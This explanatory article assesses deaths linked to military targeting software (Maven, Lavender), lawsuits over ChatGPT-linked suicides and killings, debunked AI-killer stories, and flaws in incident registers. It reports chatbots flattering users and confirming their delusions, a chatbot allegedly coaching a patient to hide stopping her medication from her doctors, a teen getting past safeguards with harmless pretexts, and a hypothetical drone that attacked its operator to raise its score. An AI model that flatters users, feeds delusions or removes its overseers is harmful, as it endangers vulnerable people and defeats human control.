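Software more clearly changed what happened in an earlier strike in Syria. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was getting a lift home from two friends after work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. According to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), the people watching missed the vehicle, but Project Maven's image recognition detected it and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

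The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not identify who was inside. A more accurate detector would have led to the same attack. Only better information about the men, or a decision to wait for it, could have saved them.

The causal link to AI is stronger here than at Minab, where the target was already on file, because the helicopters might never have fired at the vehicle without the detection. But someone else might have spotted the vehicle moments later, and the evidence for Maven's role is thin and comes from Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, it opened a second review but never released the results.

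### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia more deadly?

One strike cannot show whether AI makes bombing safer or more dangerous overall, so Shabibi examined the American campaign in Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can only compare civilian deaths before and after it arrived.

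Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after the U.S. military introduced AI, and found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. The Intercept, which published the study jointly with Airwars, headlined it *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline literally describes timing, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

Looser rules for strikes are an obvious alternative explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules meant to protect civilians there and let commanders strike more freely. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each is as accurate as before, and looser rules can make each strike more dangerous to civilians. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all"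 than the better-known American wars of the time. That freedom may have both put civilians in greater danger and led the military to send its experimental software there.

Dividing deaths by the number of strikes would account for the busier campaign, but not for the looser rules. Comparing the months between March and December 2017 with the months after would help more, because the new rules applied in both periods but Maven was used only in the second. A few strikes with many deaths could still change the result. A direct test would require the classified record of which strikes used Maven.

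The study is therefore weak evidence that Maven increased civilian deaths. It is more useful against the claim that AI has already made air strikes safer, because people who make that claim need to show an improvement, and the public record from Somalia contains no evidence of one.

### Lavender and the arithmetic of small error rates

The Israeli army's campaign in Gaza raised the same questions on a much larger scale. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants as targets. Lavender compared information about Gaza's residents, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones, with the characteristics of known militants, and gave each person a rating from 1 to 100.

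The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said the army allowed its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about 90% of the time. Those marked by mistake included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

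The army denied much of this. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute over how carefully people checked Lavender's results matters more than the one over what to call it. Six insiders described their own conduct, some of it unflattering, and their accounts are fairly strong evidence of what happened in their units, but the public cannot examine the system or the sample.

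If the officers' figures are right, the expected number of wrong targets is simple to calculate:

people marked × share marked wrongly × share of mistakes that reviewers miss

The result is 37,000 × 0.10 × 1 = 3,700 people if reviewers miss every mistake, and 1,850 if they catch half. Checking whether the target is a man would catch very few mistakes, because a male police officer or a man with a militant's old phone would pass.

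The 10% is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, sampling error alone would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked before review. The true rate could be outside that range if the sample was unrepresentative, or if the army later lowered the rating at which it treated someone as a militant. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant.

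At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 771 shifts, which 30 people could complete in 26 working days. Ten minutes might not have been enough to catch most of the mistakes, but the army could have staffed reviews of that length. The short reviews were a choice about staffing and speed, not a requirement of the software.

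None of these figures is a death toll. The army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked, and an attack on a correctly identified militant could also kill his family. Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed suspects at home, and that in the first weeks of the war it permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that rule, strikes could easily kill more bystanders than people Lavender had wrongly marked, and identifying every militant correctly would not have protected those bystanders.

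## Suicides and killings linked to chatbots

A person who asks a chatbot about suicide usually reads the reply alone, whereas an officer who gets a target from Maven is supposed to have colleagues who check it. Families and state governments have blamed chatbots, mostly OpenAI's ChatGPT, for suicides, killings and deaths after bad medical advice. In most of these cases, nobody disputes how the person died, and a record of the conversation often survives. The parties disagree about whether the person would have died without the conversation.

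### Why chatbots agree with people

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. People compare replies or click a thumbs-up, a second model learns to predict which replies they will like, and developers train the chatbot to produce more of those. People tend to like agreement, so this process can reward a chatbot for agreeing with someone who is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It is arguably a mild form of misalignment, since no developer wants a chatbot that endorses delusions.

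In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 models. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated these replies higher and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that removes sycophancy may lose customers.

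*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested how eight language models respond to delusions. Each model went through 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages, in which a simulated user grew steadily more delusional. Each reply was scored 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it went along with it and 2 if it amplified it. The average was 0.91. The models suggested help in only about a third of the replies where it was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. No patients took part, so the study did not measure how the replies would affect a person's mind.

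Real conversations go this way much less often. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a story of persecution. Any one user would rarely have such a conversation, but at that rate there would be more than 100,000 of them in hundreds of millions of conversations. Users rated conversations with this kind of potential higher than average.

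Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), a conversation with a model instructed to argue against a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories are not clinical delusions, but the result suggests that the harm comes from how developers train and instruct a chatbot.

### Long conversations and weaker safeguards

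A chatbot produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in its memory. After hundreds of messages, the developer's instructions are a tiny part of that text. Most of the rest is the user's story and the chatbot's sympathetic replies, so its next reply will most likely be similar. Developers also do much of their safety training and testing on short exchanges, so a long conversation may be unlike anything they have checked.

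OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*, promising to strengthen its safeguards "so they remain reliable in long conversations". It also admitted that some content had got past its filters, usually because the software that scores messages had underestimated how serious they were.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but length may not be the cause, because a person who believes a chatbot is alive has a reason to keep talking to it. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who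 were not harmed.

Short exchanges are not reliably safe either. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but for questions of intermediate risk, how often they answered directly didn't match the clinicians' ratings. Ryan McBain, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that conversations that start off innocuous "can evolve in various directions", which a test of single questions cannot capture.

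### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and later discussed suicide with it for months. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it had to withdraw, so the update played no part in his death.

His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI did nothing even though its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they say OpenAI had technology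 to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI replied that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said he had bypassed the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, had found information elsewhere, and had broken the terms of use. According to The Decoder, OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and filed the full transcripts under seal. The public therefore cannot judge which side quotes more fairly.

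The 100 referrals are evidence that the safeguards often worked as designed, but they also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that its software failed to detect the danger. A human counsellor would probably have tried something else after giving the same advice 100 times.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had believed that his mother was spying on him and trying to poison him.

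He had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. ChatGPT's replies endorsed several of his suspicions and put his risk of being deluded at "near zero". It is therefore well documented that the chatbot confirmed his delusions, but the claim that it led him to kill is an allegation. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe alcohol problems and suicide threats. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the chatbot cannot have started his troubles, though it could have strengthened a dangerous belief.

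The estates of mother and son have sued separately. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the bank acting for Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and that Soelberg's estate sued in a federal court about three weeks later. The first case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and the second is about whether it contributed to the suicide, so the two could reach different answers without contradicting each other.

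### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*), alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

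If the shooter had already decided to kill and the chatbot only gave him information, this was misuse. The claim then depends on whether he could easily have found the same information elsewhere and whether his messages should have alarmed anyone. In a separate suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT also encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be much weaker if the logs contain a clear statement of his intent.

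### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon who had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years, died in 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for coming off the medication and told her to hide this from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose made the same accusation in May, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

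Wan's case differs from the other three because nobody claims that she wanted to die or to hurt anyone. If the allegations are true, part of the causal chain is also easier to check, because pathologists can test for a drug and doctors know what stopping it can do. No test can show whether a chatbot's words deepened someone's despair. OpenAI could still argue that Wan had already decided to stop taking the drug.

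### What a chat log cannot settle

A chat log can show that a person asked for advice, received it and reported following it, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Raine might have told his parents, found a worse website or died anyway. This uncertainty also undermines OpenAI's defence, because the transcripts cannot show that he would have died without ChatGPT.

A person's history helps in judging whether a chatbot contributed to their suicide, but it rarely settles the question. Previous suicidal thoughts make it more likely that the person would have died without the chatbot, but they can also make the person more vulnerable to a bad reply. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents several families, sued in October over the death of Mathias Habib, 15. It says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause.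 If this is right, other explanations are less likely, but it is one side's account, and teenagers can hide a great deal from their families.

Under California law, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. A verdict against OpenAI would therefore show that jurors thought the company's conduct probably contributed to the harm in one case, but not how many people chatbots kill.

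### The courts in December 2026

| Death | State of the litigation |
|---|---|
| Adam Raine | In a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco; OpenAI denies causing his death |
| Suzanne Adams | In the same proceeding |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | In federal court, where a judge let the case continue in April 2026 |
| Florida State University victims | Private suits in federal court, one with a request for dismissal; separate suit by the state of Florida |
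| Bowen Wan | Filed in California state court in October 2026 |

None of these cases has produced a reported verdict or settlement, and the main rulings so far have been procedural. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought 12 suits together under one judge. The lawyers described eight of the suits in their request, and five of those were about deaths. Three of the five people who died were adults, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

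In the Soelberg case, OpenAI asked the federal court to wait for the state court. The judge refused because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on what caused either death.

The case that has advanced furthest is against another company, Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement left other courts to decide whether a chatbot is a "product"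 and whether its words caused a death. In a separate case, Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. This may be easier to prove than a family's wrongful death case, since a safety claim can be misleading even if nobody can show that the product caused a particular suicide.

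Florida had sued on 1 June, after an investigation that it expanded to consider criminal charges, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). No charges against OpenAI have been reported. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reported that in September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. He may doubt that existing law would support a prosecution. On 28 September he also asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures, according to Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026).

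### What OpenAI measured and changed

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was 1.2 million people a week out of about 800 million users at the time. A further 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe what people write to ChatGPT, and most of these users may have felt the same way before they opened it.

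A month earlier, OpenAI had started routing conversations with signs of acute distress to slower models that follow safety rules more consistently, and it was planning protections for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October it retrained the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI later added short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next.

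In OpenAI's tests, the share of acceptable replies to difficult prompts about psychosis and similar conditions rose from 27% to 92%, and to prompts about suicide from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Experts who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reported. These are large improvements, although 9% of replies to the suicide prompts still failed. OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the prompts, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, and none of the tests counted deaths.

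### Suicides among a billion users

The World Health Organization, in *Suicide Worldwide in 2021* (2025), estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 8.9 per 100,000 after adjusting for age. More than a billion people now use AI. If chatbots had no effect at all, and their users had the same suicide rate as everyone else, the expected number of suicides among a billion users would be:

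1,000,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 89,000 a year, or about 244 a day

The true figure could easily be 50% lower or higher, because users differ from the world population in age, sex, country and health. Even so, tens of thousands of chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no influence on them. Many would have talked to a chatbot about their troubles. If only 5% of those who died had done so, there would be about 4,450 distressing chat logs a year, far more than the number of lawsuits.

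A few dozen cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots have increased suicide. If chatbots raised the rate among users by 1%, about 890 more people would die each year, and most of their families might never read the logs or call a lawyer. A 1% reduction would prevent about as many deaths, none of which would appear in a court file. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. As with the lawsuits, nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot.

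The same problem of false alarms is why OpenAI cannot simply call for help whenever its software detects suicidal intent. At the global rate, about 1,370 of its 800 million users would die by suicide each week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million whose messages showed signs of planning, OpenAI would flag about 875 users for each death. A false alarm here does far less damage than one on a Patriot crew's screen, but sending police to hundreds of thousands of homes would also do some harm.

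### Studies that could measure the effect

Comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. National statistics are also too coarse to detect a small effect. If half a country's people used chatbots and their risk rose by 2%, the national total would rise by 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes.

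A randomised trial would avoid the first problem. It would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot known to be dangerous, but a company could give a promising new safeguard to a random half of its users a year before everyone else. At the global suicide rate, detecting a 10% difference in deaths would take about 18.5 million people in each group for a year, using the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take about 260,000 per group. OpenAI has enough users for either. Such a trial would measure whether the safeguard saves lives. To find out whether people would be better off without chatbots, researchers would instead have to offer access at random to people who do not already have it, or find places where access arrived at different times for reasons unrelated to suicide risk.

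Studies need far fewer participants to measure non-fatal outcomes than to measure deaths. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems either to use Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to wait. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among participants with depression who used it. This is encouraging for a specialised, staff-supervised product, but it provides little evidence about unsupervised use of ChatGPT, and 210 people are far too few to measure any effect on suicide.

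A case-control study would be quicker. Researchers would match each person who died by suicide with living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, then compare how both groups had used chatbots in the weeks before the death. They would need to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of a worsening crisis, perhaps by comparing equally distressed people who used models with different safeguards. Both this study and a trial that counts deaths would require companies to link private conversations to death records, with strong privacy protections.

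## False reports, and how the deaths are counted

Both sides in the lawsuits against OpenAI agree that somebody died, but no death has been confirmed in two widely shared stories about AI killing people. In one, a US Air Force drone supposedly killed its operator in a simulation, but the simulation never took place. In the other, robots supposedly shot 29 scientists in a Japanese laboratory that nobody has identified. Such stories make it harder to count deaths accurately because the main registers of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports.

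### The drone and its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned against relying too much on AI at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. The society's report described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. According to PolitiFact, training had led the software to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator when the operator refused permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

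The story sounded plausible because software trained to maximise a score can do so in ways its trainers never considered. If it earns points for destroying a site but none for obeying an operator who forbids the strike, removing the operator improves its score.

Willison (2023), a software developer's blog, quoted the passage on 1 June. A screenshot of the society's report spread on social media, and Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* presented the test as real, though even the uncorrected story involved no real death. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton had "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he said, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. Willison and The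 War Zone, a defence news site, added the correction to their posts, but screenshots already shared remained uncorrected.

### The 29 scientists

The laboratory story comes from Linda Moulton Howe, who writes about aliens. Snopes, a fact-checking site, traced it to a talk she gave in Los Angeles in February 2018. Howe said a former marine who did contract work for intelligence agencies had phoned her on 26 August 2017. He told her four military robots had shot 29 people at a Japanese robotics company that week. According to him, workers had deactivated two robots and dismantled a third, but the fourth had connected to a satellite to learn how to rebuild itself.

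In December 2018 a short clip of the talk went viral, and Katzowitz reported in the Daily Dot that it had more than 5.6 million views on Twitter. Truth or Fiction found a Facebook post from 15 December with what looked like a screenshot of a news article. Some versions moved the killings to South Korea. The story was circulating again in January 2023, when Reuters' *No evidence that four AI robots killed 29 scientists in Japan* (2023) found nothing to support it. A spokesperson for the robotics office of Japan's economy ministry told Reuters that, to its knowledge, the story had no basis in fact. PolitiFact checked a version with nearly 5,000 shares.

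Howe named neither the company nor any of the dead, and in another interview she said her source had not seen the killings himself. She attributed the lack of news coverage to a cover-up, which makes the story hard to disprove. But 29 dead scientists would leave behind families, colleagues and unfinished work, and Snopes found no reports of any such deaths or disappearances. Nobody can withdraw the story, because its source is an anonymous marine. Hamilton had told his story under his own name, so he could withdraw it within days.

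### How four registers work

The AI Incident Database is a volunteer-supported archive whose rules appear in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor, which it explains in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that reclassifies the AI Incident Database's cases. The Machine Record covers commercial robots, and its *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine* shows how it documents a death.

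| Register | Who enters a case | Evidence required | How it marks a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit one; human editors review it | At least one source supporting the essential facts | A yes-or-no "Lives Lost" field, in a set of about 100 incidents that people coded by hand |
| OECD monitor | Language models, from a news feed | News articles, which the OECD does not verify | The harm type "Physical (death)" |
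| MIT tracker | A language model classifies cases from the AI Incident Database | The reports in that database | A severity score from 1 to 5 for each of ten types of harm |
| The Machine Record | The site's operators, who also take reports from the public | One document from a regulator or court, or news from two independent websites | The label "Fatality" |

Editors of the AI Incident Database ask five questions: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, whether there was harm or a near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. Hamilton's drone fails the first question because it was a thought experiment, which the editors normally exclude. The laboratory story describes a specific event and would fail only the question about evidence.

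The AI Incident Database's editors record allegations without deciding whether each is true, so they use words such as "reportedly" in titles. They also file all reports about one event under one number. The database has several articles about Ramji Lal, a 24-year-old who died at a car parts factory in Manesar, India, in 2015. One says a robot's arm stabbed him, and another says he received an electric shock.

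The Machine Record has a stricter rule, requiring two websites, but two websites can rely on the same source. Task & Purpose and The War Zone, for example, both took the drone story from the same summit report.

The labels in the table apply to whole incidents, however many people died. The strike on the school in Minab, which killed about 157 people, and the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg would each be one fatal entry. The registers' headline totals cover every kind of harm, from fraud to wrongful arrest, so they cannot be converted into a number of deaths. The MIT tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", or potential harms, when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined it for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). The firmer death counts are narrow, such as Layne's count of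 41 deaths involving robots in American workplaces.

Searching for fatal cases by keyword still returns false matches. The AI Incident Database includes the headline "The robots are killing Tesla", which is about robots that slowed car production. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes" among the fatal accidents under the keyword "robot".

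Expert reviewers can also disagree about how severe an incident was. In a pilot for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' agreed ratings at least that well, though 0.31 is low. Reviewers would presumably agree more often on whether someone had died, but the pilot was too small to show much about that.

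### How an unconfirmed death becomes "confirmed"

The machine-written OECD entry on the Bakhmut test calls it the "first confirmed instance of AI systems causing human deaths in combat". The only public source for the test is a drone maker.

The monitor's procedure makes this kind of mistake easy. A news service groups articles about the same event. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one checks the rest. Another model then writes the title and summary from three articles in prominent outlets. If all three articles repeat one man's account, the summary depends on that account alone. The published procedure has no step for checking how the journalists know what they report. The entry also lists the affected group as "Workers", although the people said to have died were Russian soldiers.

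The OECD attaches a disclaimer that entries do not represent its official views. The disclaimer adequately warns someone reading the page, but a researcher who filters thousands of entries by "Physical (death)" may never see it.

Some entries contradict themselves. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) reports a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. But according to the explanation underneath, the robots are humanoid and the article describes no realised harm.

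### Duplicate reports

The OECD monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate entry. This is a serious problem for counting deaths that end up in court, because a suicide may make the news when the family sues, when a judge rules and when the company settles, months or years apart.

Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching OECD entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, involving four people. The number of entries increased almost tenfold, while the number of cases tripled from a base of one.

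The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but some of its entries cover many events. Its matches rose from 2 to 12, and the software's estimate of the number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, neither of which describes thousands of deaths. One is about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

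### Deaths that never reach a register

A death has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. Small differences in the pass rate at each stage compound. In a hypothetical example, if one kind of death has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another has a 70% chance, about 53% of the first kind (0.9⁶) and 12% of the second (0.7⁶) reach the database.

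Secrecy keeps many military cases from passing the second filter. Even a well-documented death in Somalia may not be counted as AI-linked as long as the record of Maven's use there stays classified. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia became known partly because its wreckage fell in a city whose defenders wanted to publicise it. A register could therefore list more deaths from experimental drones than from widely used targeting software, even if the software contributed to far more deaths.

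Press attention favours deaths that are sudden, unusual and reported in English. What enters a database also depends on who submits reports. Of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 84% came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to come across. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 565 reports about 75 self-driving car incidents in the database, with an average delay of 170 days, so recent months will look safer than they were.

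Registers can influence the press in turn. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post by the AI Incident Database saying that fraud using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) had become "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### What counts as AI

A register can also grow because people apply the word "AI" to more things. The AI Incident Database decides what to include using a growing set of rules rather than a fixed boundary. Its current guide counts perception and prediction as AI capabilities, and lets an "AI system" include mechanical parts and human operators. A camera-guided machine that people wouldn't have called AI in 1995 could qualify today.

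The meaning of "robot" is just as flexible. The Machine Record includes a palletizer, a machine that stacks goods for shipping, that killed an operator at a cheese manufacturer in February 2024. He may have gone in to straighten a crooked box, and a sweeper arm pinned him against a column. The accident closely resembles the 1984 die-casting death, but the register can include it whether or not the federal report calls the machine a robot. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) noted that injury records had no standard codes for robots, which makes it hard to tell how often robots hurt people.

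Combining very different machines in one total obscures more information than it provides. Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Time that the lack of structure in the AI Incident Database makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets".

### When deaths triple and the risk falls

The number of deaths in a register depends on three things:

reported deaths = hours of use × deaths per hour × share of deaths reported

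Suppose a register lists 10 deaths linked to a product in one year and 30 the next, and people use the product six times as much in the second year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 10 | 30 |
| Hours of use | 100 million | 600 million |
| Reported deaths per million hours | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Reported deaths have tripled, but the rate per hour has halved. With so few deaths, chance alone could explain much of the fall in the rate. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a 76% fall to a 2% rise.

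A change in reporting could matter even more. If the register recorded 25% of deaths in the first year and 50% in the second, the true totals were 40 and 60, and the death rate fell by three quarters. If the share recorded dropped from 50% to 10%, the true totals were 20 and 300, and the rate rose to two and a half times its first-year level. In both cases, the register would show 10 deaths in the first year and 30 in the second.

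Total deaths can rise while the death rate falls, if use grows faster than safety improves. In the first of those cases, 20 more people died in the second year even though each hour of use was much safer. Someone deciding whether to use a product needs the rate, while a health ministry also needs the total.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this calculation to real chatbots. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that conversations with a harmful chatbot response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% of the total to 33%.

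These figures are uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's data to every company's chatbots, and OpenAI's failure rates on difficult prompts probably overstate the share of bad responses in ordinary use. They estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. They also counted conversations rather than deaths, and a bad response doesn't necessarily lead to a death.

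### Which trends the registers can support

The registers can be useful without a complete count. They are most useful for showing that a new kind of incident has appeared, provided someone checks the original reports. They can also show that an old kind keeps recurring, such as workers dying inside a robot's work area.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the databases give a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many incidents go unreported. For deaths, that holds only after someone removes duplicates and unconfirmed cases. The OECD's 77 entries might be closer to the true number of people harmed than the four people the researchers could identify, but nobody can tell from the entries.

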